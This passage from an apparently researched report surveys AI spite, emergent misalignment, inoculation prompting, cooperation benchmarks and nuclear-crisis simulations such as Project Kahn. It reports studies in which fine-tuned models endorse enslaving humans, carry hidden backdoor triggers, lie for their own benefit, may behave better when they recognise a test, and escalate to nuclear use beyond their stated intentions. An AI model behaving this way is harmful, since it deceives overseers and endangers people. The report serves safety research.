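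Spite can also benefit an agent because others give way to it. In the game between two successors, where a fight left each side with 20 units, an agent with s above 0.5 would rather fight than accept 40 while its opponent took 60. An opponent that knew this would have no reason to demand 60. Spite then works as a commitment device, because it makes a threat believable even when carrying it out would leave the agent with less.

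DiGiovanni, Macé and Clifton, in *Evolutionary Stability of Other-Regarding Preferences Under Complexity Costs*, study when selection would favour such preferences. Their main example is a game in which each agent chooses how much to engage in an activity that helps or harms the other.

Suppose A and B both draw on a shared resource, and each unit they take is worth 30 minus the total number of units taken. If both are selfish, each takes 10 and earns 10 × (30 − 20) = 100. If instead A has s = 1/3 and B knows it, A is less reluctant to lower the value of each unit because doing so also hurts B. A therefore takes more, and B responds by taking less. A takes 12 and earns 108, while B takes 9 and earns 81.

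| | B is selfish | B is spiteful (s = 1/3) |
|---|---|---|
| A is selfish | A earns 100, B earns 100 | A earns 81, B earns 108 |
| A is spiteful (s = 1/3) | A earns 108, B earns 81 | A earns 84, B earns 84 |

When two agents' activities harm each other, each agent earns more by being spiteful, whatever the other is like. If selection favours agents that earn more, spite will spread, even though two spiteful agents earn less than two selfish ones. When the agents' activities help each other, altruism would spread for the same reason.

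Spite increases A's earnings here only if B knows about it. If B knew nothing about A's preferences and kept taking 10, A's spite would lead it to take about 11.7 and earn 97, less than it would earn by being selfish. Others are more likely to know that an AI system is spiteful if they can inspect it. The transparency that helps agents reach deals could therefore also make spite more advantageous.

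B might also see A's spite and refuse to adjust. Earlier models left out agents that commit to a fixed action. DiGiovanni and colleagues show that when these agents are included, spiteful agents can still survive, but so can agents that always take 10. If working out the best response to each opponent lowers an agent's payoff even slightly, only the fixed-action agents are stable.

Spite and altruism can return when agents face several different games. An agent with fixed actions needs a separate rule for each game, whereas an agent with a general preference can apply it to all of them. If the penalty for each additional rule is large enough, selection favours the general preference. DiGiovanni and colleagues simulated populations of ten agents playing two games over 30 rounds of selection. When one game had strong harmful side effects and the other had weak beneficial ones, the population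 became spiteful even if the harmful game made up only a small share of play. Raising that share above about a tenth made little difference. When the harmful and beneficial effects were equally strong and equally common, the population leaned towards altruism.

These results suggest that a few fiercely competitive tasks could disproportionately influence an agent's preferences, but we can't infer from them how likely this is in AI training. DiGiovanni and colleagues designed the model to explain preferences that evolved in living things, used tiny populations, and set the penalty for extra rules just high enough for general preferences to prevail.

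Macé and colleagues suggest that, during training, developers could score agents on their own results instead of their rank, replace games of pure conflict with tasks that teach the same skills, and reward agents for benefiting others. Developers could also search for situations that provoke spiteful behaviour and penalise it there.

These changes could backfire if they make an aligned system easier to exploit. In the dispute over 100 units, a selfish A has to offer B at least 50 if B has s = 1, but only 40 if B is selfish too. Removing B's spite could reduce B's share by up to 10 units if A knows about the change. Macé and colleagues expect this effect to be small, because opponents will often not know about the change or will have already made their commitments. They also think that work on spite is most likely to matter for misaligned systems, and we have no reason to want those systems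 to get better deals. They consider reducing spite only moderately more likely to do good than harm.

### What models may learn from people

Language models learn from human writing, which contains plenty of revenge and cruelty. *What is malevolence?* reports answers from more than 37,000 people in over 30 countries. About 21% agreed that they would take a punch if someone they disliked would receive two, and nearly 17% agreed that they would like to make some people suffer even if it meant going to hell with them. Agreeing with a statement is easy, so many of these people might never act this way, but language models also learn from attitudes that people express in writing without acting on them.

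Developers may add to the problem when they train a system to imitate people or to satisfy human judgements. If the people who provide examples often retaliate when it does them no good, the system may learn to value retaliation. Macé and colleagues therefore propose filtering out such examples and giving better instructions to the people who write them. They also warn that human vengefulness has sometimes gone far beyond what deterrence could explain, as in religious beliefs that sinners deserve eternal torment.

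The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Model Persona Research Agenda* proposes studying such traits through personas. On this view, a language model learns from its training text which traits tend to go together in a character. Later training turns the model into an assistant by strengthening some of these traits. If it also strengthens one trait of a malicious character, the model may start to show that character's other traits.

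The Center previously focused on measuring s-risk-conducive properties, which make a system more likely to contribute to an s-risk. Its agenda now puts more emphasis on how malicious traits emerge and how to steer them. Because the agenda also covers systems that want to create suffering outside any conflict, it gives more attention to sadism, spite and punitiveness. The Center argues that a misaligned system that is indifferent to us is preferable to a malicious one, because malice could make the outcome much worse than the destruction of everything valuable.

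*Fail safe(r) at alignment by channeling reward-hacking into a "spillway" motivation*, from the AI safety group Redwood Research, starts from a similar idea, that flawed training may give a system bad motives. It tentatively suggests preparing a relatively harmless motive, a controlled desire for reward, so that the system develops that motive instead of a more dangerous one.

### From narrow training to broad malice

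The best evidence that narrow training can change a model's wider character comes from experiments on emergent misalignment. Betley, Warncke and colleagues fine-tuned language models (trained them further on a smaller set of examples) to write code with security flaws without telling the user. When the researchers then asked questions unrelated to code, some of the models claimed that AI should enslave humans, gave malicious advice or behaved deceptively. Some models gave misaligned answers as much as half the time. The effect appeared in several models, including OpenAI's GPT-4o, though even these models sometimes behaved well.

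When the researchers changed the examples so that the user asked for insecure code for a computer security class, the broad misalignment did not appear, so the insecure code alone did not cause it. This fits the persona explanation, because someone who secretly sabotages a customer's software is a different kind of character from someone who helps a teacher. In another experiment, they trained models to write insecure code only when a particular trigger was present. These models were misaligned only when the trigger was present, so a tester who didn't know the trigger would have missed the problem.

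Even training examples with no obvious harm can have this effect. Another study on the Center's list trained GPT-4.1 on statements expressing unpopular tastes, such as in music or architecture. The model then gave misaligned answers 15.9% of the time on the questions from the original work. Further tests indicated that the unpopularity of the preferences was responsible. Removing every violent or dishonest example from a training set may therefore not be enough to prevent misalignment.

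In *"Dark Triad" Model Organisms of Misalignment*, Lulla, Collins and colleagues (2026) deliberately tried to produce models with bad characters. Psychologists call narcissism, psychopathy and Machiavellianism (a readiness to manipulate others for one's own ends) the dark triad. The researchers took seven models from OpenAI, Google and Meta and trained each to answer personality questionnaires as someone with an extreme score would. They used only 36 questions to train the Machiavellian version. For comparison, they also trained versions to give the opposite answers, which made 56 models in total.

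On a different questionnaire, the Machiavellian models averaged 4.22 out of 5 for Machiavellianism, compared with 2.73 for the original models. This is weak evidence of a change in character, because a model trained to give Machiavellian answers on one questionnaire may do the same on the next. The moral dilemmas are more informative. Some described a harmful act that was wrong whether judged by rules or by consequences. The original models endorsed the harm in 22% of these cases, and the Machiavellian models in 54%. Models trained on all three traits together endorsed it in 44%, and told lies that benefited themselves at someone else's expense in about 48% of trials, up from 34%.

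The traits were hard to separate. Even the models that Lulla and colleagues trained to be psychopathic or narcissistic scored highest for Machiavellianism. Either the training produced something closer to general malice than to a specific trait, or the questionnaire did not measure the traits separately in a language model.

### Inoculation prompting

If context affects what a model learns from an example, developers can change the context on purpose. This is the idea behind inoculation prompting. Suppose a set of training examples teaches a useful skill, but the answers also flatter the user. The method has three steps:

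1. Add an instruction to each example that explicitly asks for the unwanted trait, in this case flattery.
2. Train the model with these instructions in place.
3. Remove the instructions when people use the model.

The proposed explanation is that the model can already flatter when asked, so the instruction makes the flattery unsurprising and training does less to make it a general habit. In one demonstration from the Center on Long-Term Risk's list, every training answer was in Spanish and in capital letters. When an instruction to always speak Spanish was added during training, the model learned to use capitals but still answered in English without the instruction.

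The method has also worked in more realistic training. *Inoculation Adapters* (Riché, Tan and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which the method reduced emergent misalignment caused by reward hacking by 75 to 90%. In reward hacking, a model gets a high score by exploiting flaws in how its trainers measure success.

Inoculation prompting also has drawbacks. It works poorly if the model won't or can't show the trait on request. In reinforcement learning, the instruction can lead the model to try more of the bad behaviour. The method can also weaken the trait that the developers wanted to keep. The unwanted trait can remain and appear in response to certain prompts, including ones that merely resemble the training instruction. In tests by Riché and colleagues, even a prompt telling the model not to show the trait could trigger it.

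This last problem would be serious for a system that acts in conflicts. If its developers had used an instruction such as "be ruthless towards your opponent" to keep it from becoming ruthless in general, a frightened official might give it almost the same instruction during a crisis.

### Two attempts to repair it

Riché and colleagues replace the instruction with an adapter, a small set of additional weights that changes how a model behaves. They first train an adapter on examples that show only the unwanted trait. They then attach it to the model and keep it fixed while they train a second adapter on the mixed examples. Because the first adapter already produces the unwanted trait, training pushes the second less towards it. Finally, they discard the first adapter and keep the second.

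Adapters work even for traits that a model refuses to show. When Riché and colleagues tried to prevent a safety-trained model from learning hate speech, inoculation prompting failed because the model would not produce hate speech on request, but the adapters succeeded. A model might also refuse to act spitefully or sadistically on request. However, developers would first have to build an adapter that makes a model spiteful or sadistic, and someone could misuse it.

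Across nine test cases, the basic adapter suppressed unwanted traits strongly and left fewer hidden triggers than inoculation prompting, but it preserved less of the desired trait. Two versions with more elaborate designs preserved more of that trait than the basic adapter but left more triggers. The results were too uncertain to show how much better any of the three adapters was than the older methods.

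In *Don't Inoculate Everything*, Dymkiewicz, Farrelly and colleagues (2026) kept the instruction for all but the clean examples, which showed the desired trait without the unwanted one. They paired these with a variety of ordinary prompts instead. The clean examples were only 5% of the dataset, so the researchers repeated them until they made up a quarter of the training. This directly trained the model to keep the desired trait when the prompt didn't ask for the unwanted one.

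In all six of their test cases, this reduced how often the unwanted trait appeared without a request. On average, it also preserved more of the desired trait than ordinary inoculation did. In the three cases that involved harmful advice, it reduced broader misalignment as well. Mistakenly treating bad examples as clean made the unwanted trait appear noticeably more often, but treating clean examples as bad did little harm. Developers should therefore leave any example they are unsure about out of the clean group.

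The resulting models still showed the unwanted trait when someone asked for it. Dymkiewicz and colleagues weakened this response by replacing some of the bad answers that followed the instruction with clean ones, but replacing half of them reduced the trait by only about half. They also trained models to show the trait mainly when the request included a password, which a company could delete from messages sent by unauthorised users. This would not stop someone inside the company who knew the password.

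Neither group tested punishment or bargaining. The unwanted traits they studied included flattery, writing in verse and bad medical advice. Punitiveness would be a natural next case, because examples of excessive punishment often also contain the useful lesson that violations have consequences. Developers could ask for excessive severity in most examples and use proportionate penalties as the clean ones. But they would have to decide which penalties were proportionate, and people often disagree about this. Dymkiewicz and colleagues knew which examples were clean in their test cases because they had constructed them.

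### Will the findings apply to powerful systems?

The Center on Long-Term Risk's *A Case for Model Persona Research* calls persona research a bet that the first powerful systems will resemble today's. It says the bet could fail because future systems may have characters so unlike ours that human psychology is a poor guide to them, or because "persona" may be the wrong concept. Strong optimisation may also produce the same traits whatever character a model starts with. In the shared-resource example, a spiteful agent earned 108 against a selfish opponent, when it would otherwise have earned 100. If developers keep rewarding that difference, a kinder starting character may only delay the development of spite.

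The Center on Long-Term Risk accepts that it may have to revise its view as reinforcement learning becomes more important, but says it knows of nothing else to study now that is much more likely to apply to future systems. This is a fair reason to do the research, but it doesn't make the findings more likely to transfer. Many of the experiments also used models that have since been surpassed, such as GPT-4o and GPT-4.1.

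The earlier case for making even misaligned systems less spiteful assumed that early training has a lasting effect on their goals. Macé and colleagues point out that developers would then have to predict both which habits a system forms early and what those habits will turn into. If early training has little lasting effect, the final training objective matters more, and choosing a less competitive one could still help, unless training tended to produce systems that only pretended to share it. Macé and colleagues are not confident that anyone can make misaligned systems less spiteful, but they think some measures are easy enough to be worth trying.

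It is also unclear whether the malice in these experiments would make bargaining fail. A model that praises dictators or gives harmful advice may not be willing to accept a loss just to make a rival worse off. A purely Machiavellian agent might lie throughout a negotiation and still accept 41 units because it expects only 40 from a fight. It would be dangerous in other ways, but easier to settle with than an honest agent that hated its opponent.

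*What is malevolence?* reports that most of these traits tend to occur together in people. Training that produces general malice may well increase spite too. Researchers could test this by giving a model the dispute over 100 units before and after it becomes broadly misaligned. If the smallest share it would accept rose from 40 towards 50, even though it didn't expect to do any better in a fight than before, that would be evidence of spite.

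## How can the cooperativeness of an AI system be measured?

Most experiments on cooperation between language models have the models play short games and count how often they cooperate. That count is easy to get, but it leaves a lot out. We want to know what a system can do when interests clash, what it tends to do, and whether that tendency holds when the stakes, the partner or the wording changes. For example, a model may defect because it is ruthless or because it has misread the rules, and we can't tell which from a count of defections.

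### What a cooperation rate leaves out

Suppose A and B play ten rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma. In each round, they get 3 points each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. One version of A always cooperates. Another plays tit-for-tat: it cooperates in the first round and then copies B's previous move.

| | B always cooperates | B always defects |
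|---|---|---|
| A always cooperates | A cooperates in 100% of rounds and gets 30 | A cooperates in 100% of rounds and gets 0 |
| A plays tit-for-tat | A cooperates in 100% of rounds and gets 30 | A cooperates in 10% of rounds and gets 9 |

If B is cooperative, a version of A that always cooperates and one that plays tit-for-tat behave identically. If B always defects, it scores 50 points against the version that always cooperates but only 14 against tit-for-tat. Averaging A's cooperation rate across both partners doesn't solve the problem, because tit-for-tat would average 55%, and so would a program that ignored its partner and cooperated at random 55% of the time.

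Some researchers measure more than the cooperation rate. *Super-additive Cooperation in Language Model Agents* (2025) uses the cooperation rate as its main measure, but also records what agents do when they meet for the first time and expect never to meet again. After each match, the agents answer questions that check whether they understood the game.

### Measuring what makes conflict worse

In 2024 the Center on Long-Term Risk planned to measure traits that matter more directly for severe conflict. Taylor's *Measurement Research Agenda* proposed identifying properties that make s-risks more likely, finding ways to detect them, and using current models to learn what causes them. Although the Center has since moved on from it, the agenda is still a useful guide to what a good measurement needs.

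Some of the properties are abilities. An AI system that can act independently for long periods could do more damage in a conflict, though Taylor left tests of such abilities to other groups. A system may also lack an ability that would help it avoid conflict, such as finding a deal that benefits everyone. Other properties are tendencies, including making large threats, escalating disputes and punishing too harshly. The agenda also covers preferences such as spite and a taste for risk. Taylor counts something as a preference only if the system pursues it across a wide range of situations, including ones unlike those in its training.

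The agenda allows for several kinds of measurement, including studying a model's internal workings, but planned to rely mostly on observing behaviour. To find out whether a measurement could be trusted, researchers would:

- compare different methods of measuring the same property
- see which method better predicts behaviour in new settings when two methods disagree
- make small changes, for instance to the wording, and see whether the result changes
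- search for cases in which the method reports a property that is absent or misses one that is present.

Suppose a model scores as very punitive on a questionnaire but imposes only mild fines in a game. Researchers could then ask it to recommend penalties for rule-breakers in an online forum and check which result better predicted its recommendations.

Testing a model in new settings can reveal what it learned in training. In one experiment proposed in the agenda, researchers would train a model to be selfish in a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma, where selfishness means defecting, and then test it in situations where a selfish agent would do better by cooperating. A model that had learned to pursue its own interest would start to cooperate, whereas one that had only learned to defect would not.

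Taylor acknowledges that none of these checks can confirm that the measurements predict what would happen in a conflict between powerful AI systems. Researchers can't simulate such a conflict well enough, and may never be able to, so they can only check predictions in situations that they can create. If developers used a measurement as a training target, it would also become much less useful as a measurement, because a model might learn to pass the test without losing the underlying trait.

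### Large differences between models

*Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) tested 25 models from seven developers on 38 standard games and recorded 826,990 decisions. The models all coordinated fairly well when their interests matched. But their cooperation rates in games like the Prisoner's Dilemma ranged from 1.5% for OpenAI's GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6.

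The rates also changed greatly from one generation to the next. Among OpenAI's small models, cooperation fell from 50.3% for GPT-4o Mini to 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano, while among Google's Flash models it rose from 8.3% to 56.8%. A company that upgraded its negotiating agent to a newer model from the same developer could therefore get one that behaved very differently.

Affonso's data on how models react to their opponents are more informative than the overall cooperation rates. Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated 92.8% of the time after its opponent had cooperated and 4.5% of the time after its opponent had defected. Its cooperation rate after the first round could therefore range from about 5% to about 93% depending on the opponent, so its overall rate of 71.5% partly reflects which opponents it faced. Google's Gemini 3 Flash was even less forgiving, at 83.6% and 0.3%. Meta's Llama 3.3 70B cooperated slightly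 more after a defection than after cooperation, so an opponent could have exploited it.

Affonso told the models how many rounds they would play, and could therefore see what they did when their opponents could no longer retaliate. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated more than half the time through round nine but never in round ten. Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated 56.9% of the time in the last round, whereas people typically cooperate 10 to 20% of the time in that round. Affonso suggests that the Claude models may treat cooperation as valuable in itself, but accepts that they may just not have reasoned backwards from the end of the game.

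The comparison is less reliable than its size suggests. Sixteen mostly cheaper models played both one another and scripted opponents, with five trials per combination. The other nine, more advanced models played only scripted opponents, with one trial per combination. Anthropic's cheaper models cooperated about 40% of the time and its larger ones about 70%, but some of that gap could come from the difference in opponents. The shifts within OpenAI's small models and Google's Flash models are more convincing, because those models were all tested in the same way. Affonso also reports a total of 51,906 trials, but the trials for the two groups add up to almost 58,000.

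*Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* (Pechon-Elkins and Chun, 2026) reports a very different result with some of the same models. Seven models played a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with the payoffs used above and cooperated around 90% of the time throughout. One of the seven was GPT-5 Mini, which cooperated only 6.3% of the time in Affonso's experiment. Even if every defection had come from GPT-5 Mini, it would still have cooperated roughly 40% of the time.

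The study designs probably explain much of the difference, and neither result measures how cooperative GPT-5 Mini is in general. Pechon-Elkins and Chun let the players exchange messages, and so make promises, and did not tell them which round would be the last. The players also faced only other language models, most of which were cooperative.

Pechon-Elkins and Chun first reported that cooperation declined during the game. When they checked the transcripts, they found that a limit on reply length had cut some models off before they answered. Kimi K2, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, returned nothing in 1,498 of 1,920 turns, and the software recorded every empty reply as a defection, which made the model look uncooperative.

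### From Melting Pot to mixed groups

An agent can learn to cooperate with its training partners but fail to cooperate with others, as the agents trained by Stastny and colleagues did. Melting Pot, a set of tests for agents trained by reinforcement learning, checks for this by placing agents among unfamiliar partners in new situations. The Concordia contest of 2024 applied the same idea to language models.

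*Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2025) describes the contest, in which agents haggled over prices, negotiated an alliance between two villages, and decided whether to join a strike that would succeed only if enough workers took part. The organisers then tested the agents on scenarios the contestants had not seen. In some scenarios, most characters were copies of the contestant's agent, while in others the agent was a newcomer among characters with their own habits.

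The average agent scored 0.43 on a scale from 0 to 1, where 1 was the theoretical maximum, and only five of the 25 teams' agents clearly beat a simple baseline. Agents particularly struggled in scenarios that required persuading others or discouraging antisocial behaviour. These scores are now mainly of historical interest, because all the agents used Gemma 2, a small Google model from 2024. Several contestants reported that their agents had scored much better on the practice scenarios, so some agents may have been too closely tailored to those.

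GovSim, another test from 2024, measured whether groups of language-model agents could share a limited resource without exhausting it. When all members of a group are copies of the same model, however, their success is hard to interpret, because it may come from understanding the situation or from a shared habit that happens to work.

### Do models respond to the situation?

*Cooperation Without Adaptation* (Huynh, Pham and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment designed to distinguish these possibilities. Six players start with 40 units each. In each of ten rounds, every player puts 0, 2 or 4 units into a shared pool. If the pool reaches 120 units, players keep whatever they have left; otherwise they lose everything with probability p.

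If each player contributes 20 units, an equal share of the target, each keeps 20 for certain. If nobody contributes, each keeps 40 with probability 1 − p, an average of 40(1 − p). The group therefore does better by contributing nothing when p is below one half, and by reaching the target when p is above one half. When p is zero, a player who contributes loses money and helps nobody.

Huynh and colleagues ran 3,950 games with five models. In games between copies of the same model, four of the five contributed about 20 units whenever the risk of disaster was above zero, whether it was 10% or 100%. By contrast, groups of people in an earlier experiment reached the target in half of their games when the risk was 90% and in none when it was 10%.

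An extremely cautious player might contribute at a 10% risk, but four of the five models contributed even when there was no risk, which caution can't explain.

| Model | Average contribution at zero risk | Games that reached the target | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20.9 | 98% | 18.9 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 20.0 | 100% | 20.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.0 | 70% | 19.2 |
| Qwen3-235B | 18.0 | 2% | 10.9 |
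| Grok 4.20 | 37.4 | 100% | 5.0 |

The best possible average payoff was 25.5. Gemini and Grok both reached the target every time, but Grok kept only a quarter as much as Gemini because it went on contributing afterward. Qwen usually contributed its share for nine rounds and then stopped, so its groups gave most of what was needed but still missed the target in almost every game.

When asked in a separate conversation, Claude, Gemini and GPT-5.6 Luna mostly identified which strategy would earn more at a given risk, but they went on contributing almost the same amounts. A test of their knowledge would therefore give the wrong impression of their behavior.

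Huynh and colleagues also told the models that only their own final payoff mattered. With this instruction, Claude and Gemini contributed almost nothing at zero risk, so their earlier contributions may have partly reflected uncertainty about what the experimenters wanted. But once there was any risk, both went back to contributing about 20 units. Only GPT-5.6 Luna's contributions clearly depended on how high the risk was, rising from 7.7 units at 10% to 20.1 at 90%.

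The models' contributions depended more on their partners than on the level of risk. In games with scripted partners who always contributed the same amount, the type of partner explained at least 69% of the variation in contributions for four of the models, while the level of risk and its interaction with partner type explained at most 5%. For a player who always chose the best response, risk would have explained half of the variation. The models chose the best response in only 186 of 1,000 games with scripted partners, and in all 186 the best response was to contribute the equal share.

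Groups of six Gemini agents always reached the target, but when a Qwen agent replaced one of them, the group succeeded in only 11 of 30 games. The Gemini agents contributed exactly enough, which left no margin for a partner that stopped contributing in the last round. Groups of Claude agents, which contributed slightly more than necessary, did better with the same partner.

These findings seem to conflict with *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models* (2025), possibly because the games require different skills. That paper tested models against 240 well-known strategies for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. Within a few rounds, the models detected that an opponent had changed its strategy and adjusted their own, though they adapted less well than people. In a two-player game, copying the other side's last move is often a good response and requires no calculation. In the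 shared-pool game, a player has to add up everyone's contributions, because the prompt doesn't show the total, and then weigh them against the risk. Together, the results suggest that current models are better at reciprocating than at working out which action the incentives favor.

### Changes that should make no difference

A test can also change something that ought not to matter. Han, Huynh and colleagues (2026), in *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages*, multiplied every payoff in the Prisoner's Dilemma by the same number, which ranged from 0.01 to 1,000. The best choice stays the same, just as listing prices in cents instead of dollars doesn't change which product is cheapest. (This assumes that the agent cares only about the stated payoffs and values them in proportion to their size.)

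Five models played 10,000 ten-round games in five languages, with each model playing against a copy of itself. Grok 4.20's cooperation rate ranged from 27% to 91% depending on the scale, while Claude Haiku 4.5's ranged only from 37% to 45%. Some models became more cooperative as the numbers grew and others less, so the average across all five varied by only 15 percentage points and did not reveal how unstable Grok was.

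Han and colleagues also told each agent either that it was cooperative or that it was selfish. When no payoff was larger than 1, all five models cooperated more if told that they were selfish. With larger payoffs, Claude and Gemini followed the instruction, but Qwen and Grok still did the opposite. The payoffs in this game were penalties, so smaller numbers were better, which may have confused some models. Small decimals are also less common in text, so models may handle them differently. The experiment can't show which explanation is right.

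Cooperation also varied with the language of the prompt, but the translations were not equivalent. The Arabic and Chinese prompts described the payoffs as penalties and then told the model to maximise its reward, so we can't attribute the differences to language or culture.

Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated about 40% of the time in both Affonso's experiment and the one by Han and colleagues, but the similar rates don't confirm each other because the experiments measured different things. Han and colleagues' figure is an average over agents that had received opposite instructions, and at most scales those instructions changed the cooperation rate by about 20 percentage points.

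Rewording a test's instructions can change how one model behaves but not another. Pechon-Elkins and Chun used a game in which players receive a number from 1 to 6, claim to have that number or a higher one, and risk a penalty if the other player catches them bluffing. GPT-4o Mini bluffed on 8% of its low numbers with the original instructions, and on 65 to 67% with two plainer descriptions of the same incentives. Claude Haiku 4.5 bluffed on about 59% in all three versions, so researchers who tested only Claude might have concluded that the wording didn't matter. The plainer descriptions also made the range of permitted claims more obvious, so the experiment doesn't show exactly what changed GPT-4o Mini's behaviour.

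### Agreeing without talking

The two successors in the earlier game could avoid incompatible demands if the same division seemed obvious to both. The economist Thomas Schelling called such obvious choices focal points. For example, if two people have to name the same number from 1 to 100 without talking to each other, they often choose 1, 50 or 100.

In *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models*, Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues (2026) asked more than 20 models multiple-choice questions that earlier researchers had given to people in Amsterdam and Nottingham. They measured coordination by the chance that two randomly chosen players would give the same answer, adjusted for the number of options. Their main analysis covered seven publicly released models that anyone can run.

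When told simply to pick an answer, these models agreed with each other more often than people did. This may show only that models trained on similar text have similar habits. When told to coordinate, the models did about as well as people on the Amsterdam questions and clearly worse on the Nottingham ones, where the obvious answer often depended on culture. When asked to choose the most culturally relevant answer, they matched or outperformed people. Letting them reason for longer didn't help. One model often produced an elaborate argument and then chose whichever option came first in a shuffled list.

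Aharon and colleagues also tested two OpenAI models, GPT-oss-20B and the larger GPT-oss-120B, on a bargaining task. Without talking, two players each assign every disk on a board to one player or the other. If both assign a disk to the same player, that player gets its value; otherwise, both lose 20% of its value. The models played against choices that students had made in an earlier experiment.

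With basic instructions, both models averaged about 28.5 points. The students' choices earned an average of 18.8 points against the smaller model and 32.0 against the larger one. The larger model was therefore a much better partner, although this wasn't visible in its own score. Telling the larger model to be greedy slightly reduced its own average, to 27.3. We shouldn't conclude too much from this success, because the recorded students couldn't respond to the model or threaten it, and each side lost only a fifth of a disk's value when they disagreed.

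A model's cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma may also be a poor predictor of how it bargains. In Affonso's bargaining games, models that played one another demanded between 32 and 51% on average, and those that cooperated more elsewhere did not demand less. To learn what a model would demand in the dispute over 100 units, we probably have to test it in a dispute of that kind.

### From points to threats

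The Prisoner's Dilemma is one of the most widely discussed games in the social sciences, so a language model has probably read a great deal about it. Gemini 3 Pro did what many textbooks recommend when it defected in exactly the last round. It might behave differently in a business dispute that has the same incentives but doesn't resemble the textbook game. Affonso replaced the words "cooperate" and "defect" with neutral letters but kept the standard payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. Huynh and colleagues even named the type of game in their basic instructions.

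A model may also behave better because it recognises that it is being tested, which is easy in short games with numbered rounds and points. Bad behaviour may also depend on a hidden trigger, as it did in one of the earlier experiments with insecure code. If the trigger were a real opportunity to gain power, researchers couldn't safely reproduce it.

The stakes in these games are also trivial. When Han and colleagues multiplied the payoffs by 1,000, they changed the numbers in the prompt, but the model still had nothing to lose. Their experiment is good evidence that models are sensitive to how a game is presented, but much weaker evidence about what a model would do if its own survival or a country's safety depended on the result.

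The Prisoner's Dilemma would be a poor test of malice even with higher stakes, because defecting always earns more in a single round, so a selfish agent and a spiteful agent both defect. To tell them apart, researchers could let agent A give up 1 point to make agent B lose 5, with no further rounds and nobody watching. A selfish agent would refuse. An agent that values its own points minus s times B's would accept if 5s is greater than 1, that is, if s is above 0.2. By varying how many points A must give up, researchers could estimate how spiteful it is.

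An agent that shows no spite in a game, because it won't give up its own points to reduce another player's, might still carry out a terrible threat to protect its reputation. Sharing points fairly with a cooperative partner doesn't require the kind of restraint an agent needs to back down after its threat has failed. Simulated crises are closer to this situation, but their stakes are also imaginary.

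The worst behaviour may also be too rare for a small experiment to detect. If A would carry out a catastrophic threat in 1 of every 200 disputes, there is a 95% chance that it would not do so in any of ten games. Researchers would need about 300 games without an executed threat to be 95% confident that the true rate was below 1%, and even 1% would be far too high if the threat were destructive enough.

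### What a better test would look like

A more informative test could start with the dispute over 100 units. Researchers would first check, in a separate conversation, whether the model could work out what each side expects from a fight. If it couldn't, a refusal to settle might be a mistake rather than a sign of hostility. They would then find the smallest share the model would accept.

Next, they would change the incentives. If each side loses 30 units in a fight instead of 10, a selfish agent should accept 20 instead of 40. If every number in the dispute is ten times larger, it should accept the same percentage as before. A model that accepted no less than half in every case might strongly favor equal splits, but it might also be spiteful, because an agent with s = 1 would do the same. Testing whether the model would give up some of its own units to harm the other side would help to distinguish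 these explanations.

Researchers would also need to test the model with a variety of partners, including other developers' models, a partner that tries to exploit it, and one that breaks an agreement once by accident. A model whose disposition prevents conflict should resist exploitation without retaliating endlessly over a mistake. Huynh and colleagues recommend comparing each player's payoff with what the group could have achieved, and checking whether agents keep paying when their payments can no longer help anyone. Researchers should also record missing answers separately, publish the worst outcomes alongside the averages, and repeat the test whenever a developer releases a new version.

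Finally, they would use the results to predict what the model will do in a setting that looks nothing like a game, and write the predictions down in advance. For example, the model might spend several days managing a company's suppliers before one of them breaks a contract and the model gets a chance to retaliate. If the game results don't predict how the model treats the supplier, we have little reason to trust them as a guide to what it would do in a war.

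## How do current models behave when they negotiate, threaten and escalate?

Several research groups have put language models in charge of imaginary countries in a crisis. These experiments come closer to the conflicts we worry about than the Prisoner's Dilemma does, because a model can threaten, bluff, retaliate or back down. But nobody is really in danger, and the rules often reward aggression, so we need to know how each experiment worked to interpret its results.

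### Threats and nuclear strikes in Project Kahn

*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) describes Project Kahn, a simulation in which OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two rival nuclear powers. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against a copy of itself, for 21 games and 329 turns in total.

In each turn, a model assessed the crisis, predicted its opponent's next move, announced what it intended to do and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. Both sides moved at the same time, choosing from 30 actions that ranged from complete surrender through sanctions and conventional war to a nuclear attack on the enemy's cities. The side that acted more aggressively gained territory, and a side won the game if its lead was large enough.

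Payne reports that 95% of games escalated at least to tactical nuclear use, meaning a limited strike on a military target. In 76%, at least one side threatened a strategic strike on cities or went further.

| | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Games in which it reached tactical nuclear use or higher | 86% | 79% | 64% |
| Games in which it reached a strategic nuclear threat or higher | 64% | 29% | 36% |
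| Games in which it reached full strategic nuclear war | 0% | 7% | 14% |
| Actions that matched its announcement | 71.7% | 50.0% | 75.3% |
| Actions more aggressive than its announcement | 17.8% | 24.2% | 9.9% |
| Actions less aggressive than its announcement | 10.5% | 25.8% | 14.8% |

No model made a concession in about 650 decisions, although eight of the 30 available actions were concessions, ranging from a symbolic gesture of restraint to surrender. The mildest action any model took was to return its forces to the positions they held before the crisis, which happened 6.9% of the time. Losing models sometimes fought less fiercely.

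Claude mostly did what it announced while the stakes were low. Once it escalated to the middle of the scale, where nuclear threats and limited strikes begin, its actions went further than its announcements 70% of the time. Its opponents could see this pattern in the record of past moves but did not adapt to it. Gemini was unreliable at every level, and in one game over mineral deposits it threatened to launch nuclear weapons at the other side's population centres.

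The models also made 285 explicit threats of the form "if you do X, we will do Y", and the other side de-escalated on the next turn after 27% of them. GPT-5.2 made 241 of these threats and Claude made 34. Their threats succeeded at about the same rate, although GPT-5.2 often failed to follow through. Opponents de-escalated less often after a model used tactical nuclear weapons, in 18% of cases according to Payne's main text and 14% (4 of 28) according to an appendix.

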